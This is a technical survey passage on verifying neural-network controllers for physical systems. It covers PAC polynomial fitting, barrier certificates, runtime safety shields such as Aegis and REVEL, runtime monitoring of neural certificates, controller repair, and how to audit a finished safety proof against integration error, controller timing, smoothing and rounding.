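The figure of 0.08 is uncertain. It is how much the collision result changed when Farooq and Iqbal halved the calibration data. If that result was already the total over all pairs, multiplying 0.08 by 21 is far too pessimistic. But one experiment does not show how large the error could be, so 0.08 is not a true worst case. Simulation of seven drones gave a collision rate of 0.38%, so the system may well meet the limit, but the worst-case calculation does not establish that it does.

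Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing each estimated probability with a confidence interval and having PRISM compute the worst result the intervals allow. They expect this to raise the five-drone figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The change would account for the error in modelling the surrounding drones, but not for the disagreements between trees and networks.

### Fitting a polynomial with a statistical guarantee

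For continuous actions, sampling can limit the size of the error as well as count disagreements. The method is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) fitting. It draws K states at random, runs the network on each, and chooses the polynomial p that minimises the largest difference e from the network π:

minimise e, subject to |π(sᵢ) − p(sᵢ)| ≤ e at every sampled state sᵢ.

The unknowns, e and the polynomial's coefficients, all appear linearly, so this is a linear program that standard software solves quickly.

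The guarantee for states outside the sample comes from Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*. For a convex problem with κ unknowns, they show that it is enough to draw

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + κ)

independent samples. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the solution violates its constraint on at most a fraction ε of all cases. Here, a violation is a state where the polynomial differs from the network by more than e.

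For example, a polynomial of degree 4 in two state variables has 15 coefficients, so κ = 16. With ε = 0.01 and η = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives

K ≥ 200 × (13.8 + 16), or 5,964 samples.

ε is the share of states, weighted by how likely the sampling is to pick them, on which the polynomial's error may exceed e. η is the allowed probability that the random sample is unrepresentative and leads to a polynomial that misses this target. Campi and colleagues note that η can be made tiny without greatly increasing K because it appears inside a logarithm. Lowering η from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises K only to 8,727, whereas lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises K to 59,632.

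The formula does not require a Lipschitz constant, and it remains practical as the number of state variables grows. A polynomial of degree 4 in six variables requires about 45,000 samples, whereas a grid fine enough to prove an error bound in six variables can require 10¹⁴ cells. Sampling requires fewer points because its guarantee excludes a fraction ε of the states and does not bound the error there.

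That fraction can include the states where the system spends most of its time. Suppose the samples are uniform over a square with sides of length 4. A square with sides of 0.4 covers one percent of that area, and a closed loop that settles near the origin may spend almost all its time inside a square of that size. The network could then differ from the polynomial by more than e at nearly every step without contradicting the guarantee. The guarantee is also too weak for barrier certificates, because the argument that extends them to the network in continuous time needs the error to be small at every point on the boundary of the invariant. In two dimensions the boundary is a curve, which has no area, so even a guarantee covering 99.9999% of the area permits a large error along the whole curve.

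An engineer can instead sample from states that occur in operation. But successive states of one run are not independent, so the engineer should take only one randomly chosen state from each run. The guarantee then applies to runs with the same controller and the same distribution of starting states.

The fit can also be poor at the prescribed sample size. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, used the same formula to approximate properties of Markov models with uncertain parameters, and found that the linear program could overfit, producing polynomials with large coefficients that generalised badly. They added a penalty on large coefficients and checked the results on independent samples. This check is simple and works for any fitting method. If the error stays below a fixed e on all 3,000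 fresh, independent states, then with 95% confidence it exceeds e on less than 0.1% of the sampled distribution.

### Proofs for the fitted polynomial

In *Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Reinforcement Learning and PAC Approximation*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) at East China Normal University train a network by reinforcement learning, fit a polynomial to it with a PAC guarantee, and search for a barrier certificate for the plant under the polynomial controller. The certificate proves that the polynomial controller is safe even if the polynomial fits the network poorly, because the safety proof does not use the PAC guarantee.

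*Learning-Aided Reach-Avoid Controller Synthesis with Formal Guarantees for Stochastic Systems* (2026) applies the same fitting method to plants with random disturbances and states that the network is only an intermediate step. Its certificate B is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state, and is at least 1/(1 − δ) at every unsafe state. Outside the goal, the expected value of B must fall at each step. The probability that B ever reaches 1/(1 − δ) is therefore at most 1 − δ, so the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least δ.

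In a two-variable collision-avoidance task, the network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the polynomial had degree 4. The certificate guaranteed a success probability of at least 92.68%, and simulation gave 95.12%. For a six-variable drone model, the polynomial was linear (degree 1), and the guarantee was only 63.99%, compared with 89.92% in simulation. These probabilities are for the polynomials. The experimental results do not show how far the polynomials differ from the networks, which someone deploying a polynomial does not need to know.

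The fitted polynomial can support a guarantee about the network only if it has an error interval that holds at every state. Zhao and colleagues used such an interval in 2025.

### When samples are enough, and how to report them

Fidelity is good enough for comparing candidate programs early on and for finding states to add to the training data, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim about the network. If the network can run in a simulator, testing it for the safety property is more direct and usually no harder.

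Testing on sampled runs can be sufficient when the requirement is itself a probability, the distribution of starting states is known, and the permitted failure rate is not too low. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent runs without a failure, while showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. No number of sampled runs is sufficient if the requirement covers every starting state, or if an adversary can choose the starting state.

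The confidence interval must also work when failures are rare. If a test finds no failures, the common formula based on the normal distribution gives an interval of zero width at a failure rate of zero. *CORE-RL* (2026) therefore uses the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and is valid for any number of independent runs. If 10,000 runs produce no failures, its one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%.

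A report of sampled evidence should state which controller was tested, the number and length of the runs, and how the starting states were chosen. For the five drones, an accurate statement would be: "In 10,000 simulated runs of up to 200 steps from uniformly random positions, the networks collided in about 0.2% (95% interval 0.12% to 0.31%)." The result for the trees should be stated separately: "In a model built from decision trees and estimated neighbour behaviour, the calculated collision probability is 0.3%." Calling the networks "verified" would merge the two claims. Farooq and Iqbal avoid this in their discussion, where they write that they verify a probabilistic abstraction and do not claim provably conservative bounds, but their title refers to formal verification of the learned policies.

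## Deploying the program as a shield or in place of the network

A verified program can keep a plant safe even if nobody can prove anything about the network. The engineer can let the network act and keep the program as a backup, or replace the network with the program.

### How a shield works

At every control instant, the shield of Zhu and colleagues takes the current state s, the network π, the program P and its proved invariant φ, and does the following:

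1. Compute the network's action π(s) and predict the next state, s′ = s + f(s, π(s)) × t.
2. If s′ lies in φ, apply π(s).
3. Otherwise, apply P(s).

The shield tests whether s′ lies in φ by evaluating the barrier polynomial at s′ and checking its sign. If the program has several branches, s′ can lie in the invariant of any branch, and P(s) comes from a branch whose invariant contains the current state s.

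A simpler shield that rejected only unsafe next states would often act too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the next state is still safe, but no action can prevent the collision. The invariant excludes such states because it contains only states from which the program can continue safely.

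The safety proof is by induction. The first state is in φ because φ contains every starting state. Suppose the state at step k is in φ. If the shield accepts the network's action, the next state is the predicted one, which the shield has found to be in φ. If the shield rejects the action, the program acts instead, and its own proof guarantees that the next state is in φ. Every state of the run is therefore in φ, which contains no unsafe states.

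This argument does not depend on how the network chooses its actions. The plant would stay safe even if the network produced random numbers, though it would do nothing useful. The argument also allows other substitutes for a rejected action, such as the permitted action closest to the network's. The program's action is convenient because it is always available and takes almost no time to compute.

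The run has to start inside φ. The shield has no proved action to fall back on outside φ, where the Duffing program, for example, aborts. The prediction also has to be accurate, because otherwise the shield may accept an action that takes the plant out of φ.

If disturbances such as gusts of wind can affect the plant, the shield must check every possible next state rather than a single predicted one. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses a worst-case model that returns the set of all possible next states, and its shield accepts the network's action only if the whole set lies in φ. The program's invariant must hold under the same disturbances.

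The disturbances must never exceed the limits assumed for them. Zhu and colleagues assume these limits can be estimated by fitting a normal distribution, but a normal distribution has no largest value. If the limit is three standard deviations and the disturbances are independent, the disturbance will exceed it in about 13 steps of a 5,000-step run.

### Results on 15 plants

Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 benchmarks with between 2 and 18 state variables, using 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps for each. In one benchmark, a pendulum had to stay within 30° of upright. It entered the unsafe region 41 times under the network alone and never with the shield, which overrode only 414 of five million decisions, or about 0.008%.

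The next table shows ten of the 15 benchmarks, including all eight in which the network alone failed. The pendulum here is the one with the 23° limit. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles.

| Benchmark | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Overhead | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
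| Data-centre cooling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.69% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Platoon of four cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
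| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields prevented every failure, as expected from the proof when the simulator and the shield use the same step equation. The result therefore mainly confirms that the software works. It does not show whether the equation describes a real machine.

The overhead was below 10% everywhere except in the oscillator. A shield adds computing time even if it never intervenes, because it makes a prediction and evaluates the barrier polynomial at every step.

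### Why interventions outnumber failures

The shield intervened roughly once per failure in the quadcopter and the small platoon, but 38 times per failure in cart-pole, 27 in the large platoon and 253 in the oscillator.

One reason is that a single correction is rarely enough. The plant moves only a little in 0.01 seconds, so the network then receives almost the same state and proposes almost the same unsafe action. Zhu and colleagues observed this in the platoon of eight cars, where the program had to act several times before the cars reached a state that the network could handle. Without the shield, the same episode would have counted as one failed run. They report that every state in which this shield intervened was unsafe for the network.

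A shield can also intervene when there is no danger. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the shield's interventions on the oscillator prevented an unsafe decision, while about 24,000 did not. They attribute the unnecessary interventions to the heavy penalty for unsafe states during synthesis, which made the program favour safety over similarity to the network.

Finally, each intervention changes the rest of the run. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* that the new path may avoid the original violation but lead to dangers the network would not have encountered on its own.

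Intervention counts are a poor measure of a shield's quality unless the network and set-up stay the same. In Zhu and colleagues' separate experiment on certificate degrees, a degree-4 shield for the self-driving car intervened 128,851 times, compared with 236 here. They do not explain the difference.

### Permissiveness

A shield is *permissive* if it rarely blocks actions that would have been safe. A small invariant becomes a nuisance when leaving it would improve the network's performance. For the pendulum with the 90° limit, the invariant covers much less than the permitted range, but the shield never interrupted the network because the network kept the rod close to upright anyway.

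A shield can block a safe action, as an example from the Duffing oscillator shows. At position 0 and velocity 3.97, the published second barrier function is about −1.0, so the state is just inside the second invariant. If the network proposes an action of 3, the predicted next state is (0.04, 3.976), where the second function is about +0.7 and the first is about +280. Both values are positive, so the shield rejects the action and applies the second rule's action, −9.3, instead.

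Yet the velocity limit is 5, and the energy at the predicted state is only 7.9. By the earlier energy argument, the first rule keeps the oscillator safe in continuous time if it starts with an energy below 12.5. The network's action was therefore harmless. The shield blocked it because neither of its two invariants covered the predicted state.

One remedy is to add invariants. If the engineer proves another rule safe on another region, the shield can accept any next state in the union of all the regions, so adding a region never makes the shield more restrictive. Here, the engineer could reuse the first rule with the low-energy region as its invariant, after the small correction that the stepwise model requires. Raising the degree of the certificate, as in the earlier comparison, often helps too.

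A shield that accepts every action leading to a safe next state can still let the system reach a state from which no controller can avoid an accident. Kresse and colleagues call the set of such states the *losing set*. The most permissive safe shield would block only the actions that lead into this set, but computing the set exactly is often intractable.

### Lighter shields with Aegis

Shi and colleagues' tool, *Aegis*, replaces the barrier polynomial with a much simpler test. Its shield for a quadcopter computes

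K = −0.48 × angle − 1.29 × angular velocity

and applies K if the network's action differs from it by more than 0.59. Otherwise, the network's action goes ahead. The shield doesn't predict the next state.

Aegis starts from a linear rule that a standard method of control theory provides. It then computes the set of starting states from which this rule keeps a linear model of the plant safe forever, and adjusts the rule until the set contains every required starting state. To find the threshold λ (0.59 in the example), it runs simulations with different values and uses Bayesian optimisation to minimise

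log(V + 1) − N/(I + 1),

where V is the number of safety violations, I the number of interventions and N the number of interventions that were necessary.

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with Zhu and colleagues' method on eight control systems. The figures are averages.

| | Zhu and colleagues' shields | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in 1,000 runs (79 without a shield) | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
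| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Time to synthesise the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

Aegis had lower overhead on every measure, but its guarantee is weaker. The proof covers only the linear rule acting alone on a linear model, not the rule combined with the network, because the threshold for switching to the rule comes from simulated runs. A thousand runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% of such runs fail. A badly chosen threshold can make a shield unsafe even if its rule is proved. When Shi and colleagues chose the threshold at random, the shielded systems had an average of 117 violations in 1,000 runs, more than the networks had without a shield.

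The threshold test could still support a proof, because it keeps the action applied to the plant within λ of the rule's action. Such an error bound is hard to prove for a network. If a barrier certificate for the rule tolerates errors of up to λ, the shielded system is safe whatever the network does. For the first Duffing rule, the earlier calculation with the published certificate suggests a threshold of about 0.5 after allowing for the control delay. A threshold that small might interrupt the network often, even far from danger, so the shield could lose some of the permissiveness that Aegis gains.

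### Running the program alone

If the program runs alone, the engineer doesn't need a runtime prediction or an argument about the network. A program with a single linear rule doesn't even have to evaluate its barrier polynomial while it runs.

Deploying the program in place of the network reduces performance. In all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks, the program alone took longer to settle than the shielded network. On cart-pole, it needed 1,913 steps (about 19 seconds) instead of 681 (about 7 seconds). On the DC motor, the difference was less than 3%, which hardly justifies running a 440-neuron network and a shield.

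Shi and colleagues' results make shielding look less attractive. Their networks settled in an average of 13.3 steps alone and 23.6 steps with an Aegis shield, while the linear rules alone took 25.1. The shield thus removed most of the networks' advantage. The size of the delay is puzzling because the shield intervened only 313 times in 1,000 runs. If the same runs produced both figures, each intervention would have delayed settling by about 33 steps on average. Shi and colleagues describe the delay as a trade-off for safety, but that does not explain why so few interventions would delay settling so much.

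An engineer should therefore measure the network alone, the shielded network and the program alone on the actual task. If the shielded network is barely faster than the program, the program is the better choice.

A shielded network can also fail to finish its task, because the proof covers only safety. If the network kept steering the system towards the edge of φ and the program kept steering it back, the system could stay safe forever without finishing the task.

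### Joining a polynomial and a network

A hybrid controller combines the program and the network in one control law instead of switching between them. For example, it could limit the network's output to between −0.5 and 0.5 and add it to the program's action, so that the network would refine the program's basic control. As with the threshold test, the limit on the network's influence holds by construction, so a certificate that tolerates an error of 0.5 holds for any network used this way.

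In *Hybrid Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems Subject to Reach-Avoid Constraints*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combine a polynomial and a network in a controller designed to be easy to verify but still flexible. They build it using reinforcement learning, low-degree polynomial fitting and *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. They then search for a barrier certificate and a Lyapunov-like function, which proves that every run from the starting set reaches the goal. Their benchmarks include several systems with many state variables. Because the method builds a new controller, it does not help engineers who must keep an existing network unchanged.

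### Improving the shield during training

Zhu and colleagues build the shield after training, when the network may already have caused accidents while learning. A shield that is present from the start prevents them, but a fixed one may also keep the network from discovering better behaviour. Anderson and colleagues' method, *REVEL*, therefore updates the program as the network learns. It begins with a simple program that an engineer has written and proved safe, and repeats three steps:

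1. *Lift*: train a network to imitate the current program.
2. *Update*: improve the network by reinforcement learning while the program shields it.
3. *Project*: fit a new program to the shielded network and prove the new program safe.

The programs consist of linear rules for different regions. The third step refines a program by cutting a region in two and fitting a separate rule to each part. To keep the rules safe, it finds a box of coefficient values around the current rule and uses a single proof to show that every rule in the box is safe. It then adjusts the coefficients towards the network's behaviour, and if they leave the box, it moves them back to the nearest point inside. The method never has to verify the network.

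Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL on ten benchmarks with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a method that tries to keep safety violations below a limit, and with a fixed shield. Both unshielded methods violated the safety requirement during training in eight of the ten benchmarks. REVEL performed better than the fixed shield in four. In a cruise-control task, the car with the fixed shield slowed down early, while REVEL's car closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash. The two unshielded methods learned controllers that crashed.

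The repeated proofs are slow. In eight benchmarks, updating the shield took 87% of the training time on average. In the slowest, it took about 7.7 hours, compared with 72 minutes for the network. The pendulum and cruise control had simpler safety requirements, and updating their shields took less than 10% of the training time.

Frequent interventions also slow learning, because the network gets no useful information about its own choice when the program acts instead. Anderson and colleagues' performance bound therefore gets worse as interventions become more likely. Their safety requirements cover a limited time, and the guarantee depends on a worst-case model written by hand for each plant and not updated during training.

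### Checking a certificate while the system runs

The shields described so far all rely on a safety proof finished before deployment. If the certificate is itself a neural network, checking it over the whole state space may take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks it only in the part of the state space that the system could soon enter.

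At each step, the monitor computes a set containing every state the system can reach within a chosen lookahead time. It needs limits on the control action but no access to the controller. If that set doesn't touch the unsafe set, the system is safe for that time. Otherwise, the monitor finds a point on the certificate's boundary and checks the barrier conditions there and on neighbouring pieces of the boundary. If a condition is violated, the monitor issues a warning and switches to a backup controller if one is available.

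The system keeps moving while the monitor runs a check. Suppose the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds and has to give at least 2 seconds' warning. Each check must then cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. The next result arrives at most 0.2 seconds after the current check began, so the current check still covers at least 2 seconds ahead at that point.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a six-variable model of a satellite approaching another in orbit. A static verifier took 50 seconds to check a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons and did not finish within two hours on one with eight layers of 16. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. But the soundness theorem requires every check to finish on time, and the slow ones are likely to occur near the certificate's boundary, where the monitor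 has many pieces to check and the system has little time left.

The lookahead time strongly affects how often the monitor raises a warning. For a certificate that static verification had shown to be invalid, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. These warnings concern the certificate and don't mean that the satellite would have left its safe region.

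A runtime warning helps only if a safe controller can take over. A verified program is a natural choice, but its proof holds only inside its own invariant, so the switch must happen while the system is still inside it. If the neural certificate fails near its boundary, there may be no time to switch. Runtime checking therefore reduces the work of verifying a neural certificate, but the system still needs a backup that has been proved safe.

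Static and runtime checks can also be combined. Henzinger and colleagues cite *verification-guided shielding*, which uses verification before deployment to find the regions where a shield is needed.

### Repairing the controller before deployment

A shield corrects the same mistake every time the network makes it. Kresse and colleagues' repair method, described earlier, instead changes the controller once, in the cells where a failed reachability analysis shows a problem, so the repaired controller needs no monitor.

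For cruise control, the method repaired all five controllers tested and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. Information about the losing set made verification and repair much faster. With starting distances of up to 30, they took 163 seconds without this information, 29 seconds when the method learned part of the set along the way, and 3 seconds when the researchers supplied the exact set.

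The repairs can be very small. In the spacecraft docking task, the controller with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. A controller for a car moving in two dimensions had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The method changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the verifier then proved the controller safe. The researchers did not have to find out whether the original controller had a rare fault or the over-approximation included states that the car cannot reach. Either was possible, because the simulated runs had almost never visited some of the changed cells.

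The method works only on controllers with such cells, and the experiments cover only systems with few state variables. For an ordinary network that cannot be changed, a shield is still more practical.

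## Auditing a finished proof

A correct proof can still fail to protect a real machine if the plant does not follow the equation in the proof, the controller acts at different times than the proof assumes, or the deployed program differs from the verified one. The certificate may also contain numerical errors. A reviewer can check for all of these problems without repeating the search for the program.

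### The plant equation

Zhu and colleagues prove their programs safe for a formula that advances the system's state in steps of 0.01 seconds and treats the state's rate of change as constant during each step. Their proofs do not cover the states between steps or the formula's approximation error.

Because of this error, a controller can be proved safe and still cause an accident. Suppose a variable x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to x, much as the angle of a falling rod grows at first. After five seconds, x is actually 148.4, but the formula, which multiplies x by 1.01 at each of 500 steps, gives 144.8. A proof that x stays below 146 during that time would therefore be correct for the formula but wrong for the plant.

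In other cases the formula is too pessimistic. At the Duffing state (−2.568, 2), one step of the formula makes the published E₁ rise slightly, but in a more accurate calculation with the same action, E₁ falls from −0.38 to −1.23.

A reviewer should therefore ask for a bound on the error. Over a step of length t, the error in a variable is at most t²/2 times the largest magnitude of its second derivative. Near that Duffing state, the second derivative of the velocity has a magnitude of about 50, so the velocity is off by about 0.0025 per step. The barrier conditions can account for this as a disturbance of 0.25 in the velocity's rate of change. Zhu and colleagues note that Runge–Kutta methods are more accurate, but a proof must still bound their error.

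A proof that covers only the control instants needs a margin to account for motion between them. If the position changes by at most 5 units per second, it moves at most 0.05 units during a 0.01-second step, so it is enough to prove that the position at each control instant stays more than 0.05 units inside its limit.

The equation may also be an approximation even before time is divided into steps. Zhu and colleagues use a Taylor approximation for the pendulum's sine term. If it stops at the cubic term, its error is below 0.0001 at 23° but about 0.075 at 90°. For plants with unknown dynamics, they suggest inferring the equation from experiments, but the proof then covers only the inferred model.

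Simplifying the plant can even reverse the result. In VerticalCAS, an ARCH-COMP benchmark, neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. After most advisories, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, and the aircraft must stay safe whatever the pilot chooses. Some tools cannot handle every choice efficiently, so the organisers allow simpler versions in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV all verified the system with the first pilot and found a collision risk with the second. A reader told only that the system was "verified" would not know which pilot had been assumed.

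An audit should also check how the proof models disturbances. The unicycle benchmark includes a small bounded error in the vehicle's acceleration. JuliaReach's developers model it as an unknown constant, so their proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

### The timing of the controller

A digital controller holds each action until the next control instant, and this delay can make a stable system unstable. Suppose x changes at a rate equal to the action a, and the controller applies a = −50x. If the controller reacts continuously, x shrinks to zero. If it acts only every 0.05 seconds, each period changes x to

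x − 50x × 0.05 = −1.5x,

so x alternates in sign and grows 58-fold in ten periods. A proof for the continuous controller would say nothing about the digital one.

The ARCH-COMP benchmarks specify digital controllers, but the tool immrax assumes continuous feedback. In 2025 this assumption changed the result for the single pendulum. In that benchmark, the network acts every 0.05 seconds, and the pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. The other four tools verified this. With continuous feedback, a simulated run from one corner of the starting set was still above 1 radian at 0.5 seconds. Both results can be correct because they describe different closed loops.

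Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list a second disagreement, over a benchmark in which the network controls the orientation of a rotating body. In their results table, they list immrax as having found a violation, but in their description of the same result, they write that it verified the benchmark. The 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues contains the same contradiction. The pendulum is therefore the only clear evidence that timing changed the outcome, and a reviewer should check a tool's output as well as the summary table.

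The reviewer should also measure the time between reading the sensors and applying the action, because even a proof for a digital controller may assume that this delay is zero.

### The program that actually runs

Wang and Zhu write their controllers as if-then programs, but their tool, VEL, verifies a smoothed version. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the branch condition depends on the sign of

B = 28.33x + 4.23y + 4.16.

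The if-then program applies the first rule when B is zero or positive and the second rule otherwise. The smoothed program applies

σ(B) × first rule + (1 − σ(B)) × second rule,

where σ(B) = 1/(1 + e^(−B)) rises from 0 to 1 as B increases. Far from the branch, one rule has almost all the weight. At the branch, each has half.

At the state (−0.22, 0.49), B is almost zero. The published first rule gives an action of −5.34, the second gives −0.33, and the smoothed program gives −2.83. The smoothed action differs by 2.5 from the if-then program's action on either side of the branch. The next table shows how this difference shrinks as x moves away from the branch while y stays at 0.49. Its last column uses −6.79x in the first rule because the published sign is probably a misprint.

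| x | Weight of the second rule | Difference in action, as published | Difference in action, with −6.79x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.17 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| −0.12 | 6% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| −0.02 | 0.3% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A difference of 2.5 that lasts for one control period of 0.05 seconds changes y by about 0.125, more than the width of the target square. The smaller difference of 1.0 changes y by half the square's width. The smoothing also matters near the obstacle. Just above the obstacle's right-hand edge, at (−0.25, 0.4), the first rule has a weight of 23%, although the if-then program would not use it.

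The simplest solution is to deploy the smoothed program, which requires computing one exponential per branch at each control step. Otherwise, the engineer has to verify the if-then version by splitting sets of states at the branch. Multiplying B by 10 would make the smoothed region ten times narrower, but the two programs would still differ, and the steeper curve would be harder to enclose in a Taylor model.

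A similar mismatch can arise if a proof leaves out the scaling or offset applied to the network's output, because the proof would then be about a different controller. In ARCH-COMP's TORA benchmark, one controller's action is the network's output minus 10, while the other two multiply the output by 11.

### Rounding errors in the certificate

Sum-of-squares solvers usually work with floating-point numbers, so their answers satisfy the required equations only approximately. A tiny error can make a condition false. For example, the polynomial x² − 2x + 1 is never negative because it equals (x − 1)², but if rounding changes the final 1 to 0.999999, the polynomial is negative at x = 1.

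Barrier certificates from such solvers carry the same risk, so *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) adds a symbolic check to its method to guard against numerical error.

One check converts the solver's answer into exact fractions. For the polynomial x² − 2x + 2, a solver might return the matrix with rows (2.00000003, −0.99999998) and (−0.99999998, 1.00000001), which represents a slightly different polynomial. Rounding the entries to whole numbers gives the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), which represent the original polynomial exactly. The rounded matrix is positive semidefinite because its first entry, 2, and its determinant, 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, are both positive.

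For larger problems, rounding alone rarely gives an exact match. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) describes rounding the entries to fractions, then solving a least-squares problem to find nearby fractions that satisfy the equation exactly. It also describes computing the exact error left after rounding and weakening the proved bound enough to cover it. *Exact Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Sums-Of-Squares Representation* (2011) uses rational coefficients for safety proofs. *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* (2013) passes the fractions to Coq, a proof assistant that checks the final equation. It notes that rounding and then adjusting the fractions fails when the problem leaves no slack, although there is a partial workaround.

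An SMT solver can also check a certificate, and *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses Z3 and dReal for this. dReal may report a false violation, but this can only cause it to reject a valid certificate, not accept an invalid one.

Zhu and colleagues find their certificates with Mosek, a numerical solver, and use Z3 to confirm that the invariants cover the starting set. Z3 could also check the three barrier conditions. That check should use the same coefficients as the deployed shield, because rounding a valid certificate for storage or printing can invalidate it.

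A reviewer can check parts of a certificate by hand if the margins are large enough. For the three-branch pendulum program, the published coefficients are rounded to whole numbers. On the edge of the unsafe set where the angle is −23°, and with both variables in radians, the first certificate has a minimum of about 6, at an angular velocity of about 0.09 radians per second. Rounding could change that value by less than 1, so the certificate is positive along this edge, as required. Checking the condition on how the certificate changes from step to step still requires a solver.

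### When the plant changes

A safety proof no longer applies if the plant changes in a way the proof did not allow for. Zhu and colleagues tested how quickly they could replace the shield after such a change. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, changed the environment, and synthesised a new program and certificate without retraining the network. They ran each system 1,000 times.

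| Change | Failures without shield | Time to make new shield | Interventions | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 | 2.91% |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 | 8.11% |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 | 6.53% |
| Self-driving car: new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 | 8.42% |

Each new program needed only one linear rule, and the shields prevented the failures. Training one of the networks from scratch took at least 1,500 seconds, so making a new shield was at least 2.6 times as fast. Continuing to train the existing network might have taken less time than training from scratch, but it would not have produced a safety proof.

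Zhu and colleagues report no settling times for the shielded networks after the change, so their results do not show how well the networks performed their tasks. The car's shield intervened about 108 times per run, and a network that needs this much correction may be a poor controller for the new environment even if the shield keeps it safe.

The method also requires someone to notice the change and supply the new equation. If a pendulum gradually gains mass, the old shield will keep running with an outdated prediction. If the engineer expects such changes, it is safer to verify the program for a range of masses from the start. This may require a more cautious program or a smaller invariant, but the proof remains valid throughout the range.

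### The size of the systems

The next table compares several systems. The first four rows are from Zhu and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, the guarantee covers both the program and the shielded network for unlimited time under the stepping formula. A size like "240 × 200" means hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons.

| System | State variables | Network | Program | What the guarantee covers |
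|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 240 × 200 | 3 linear rules | program and shielded network |
| Pendulum, heavier | 2 | 1,200 × 900 | 1 linear rule | program and shielded network |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 500 × 400 × 300 | 1 linear rule | program and shielded network |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 240 × 200 | 1 linear rule | program and shielded network |
| Unicycle, Wang and Zhu | 4 | none imitated | branches over linear rules | program, fixed time |
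| Collision avoidance, *Learning-Aided Reach-Avoid Controller Synthesis* | 2 | 256 × 256 | polynomial of degree 4 | program, with probability at least 92.68% |
| TORA, Dutta and colleagues | 4 | 300 neurons | new polynomial at each step | network, fixed time |
| Quadrotor, Sasaki and colleagues | 12 | 64 × 64 × 64 | none | network, fixed time |

The size of the network hardly limits the search for a program, because the search only queries the network for its actions. The largest pendulum network has about 1.1 million parameters if its layers are fully connected, while its linear surrogate program has at most three. Network size can limit the proof of an error bound, however, because that proof requires analysing the network itself.

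The number of state variables matters more, since the sum-of-squares problem grows rapidly with it. Even the largest examples are simpler than one would expect from their number of variables. The system with 18 variables is a two-variable oscillator whose signal passes through a filter with 16 variables, and the one with 16 variables describes eight cars with the same task. These results do not show that the method would work for a robot with 16 joints that interact in complicated ways.

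### Controllers that use a camera

All of these controllers receive the state as a short list of numbers. A controller that uses a camera receives an image, and even a 100 × 100 pixel greyscale image contains 10,000 numbers. Besides handling this many inputs, a verifier has to predict which image the camera will produce in each state to follow the closed loop. The image depends on lighting, weather, surrounding objects and dirt on the lens, and no equation describes all of these.

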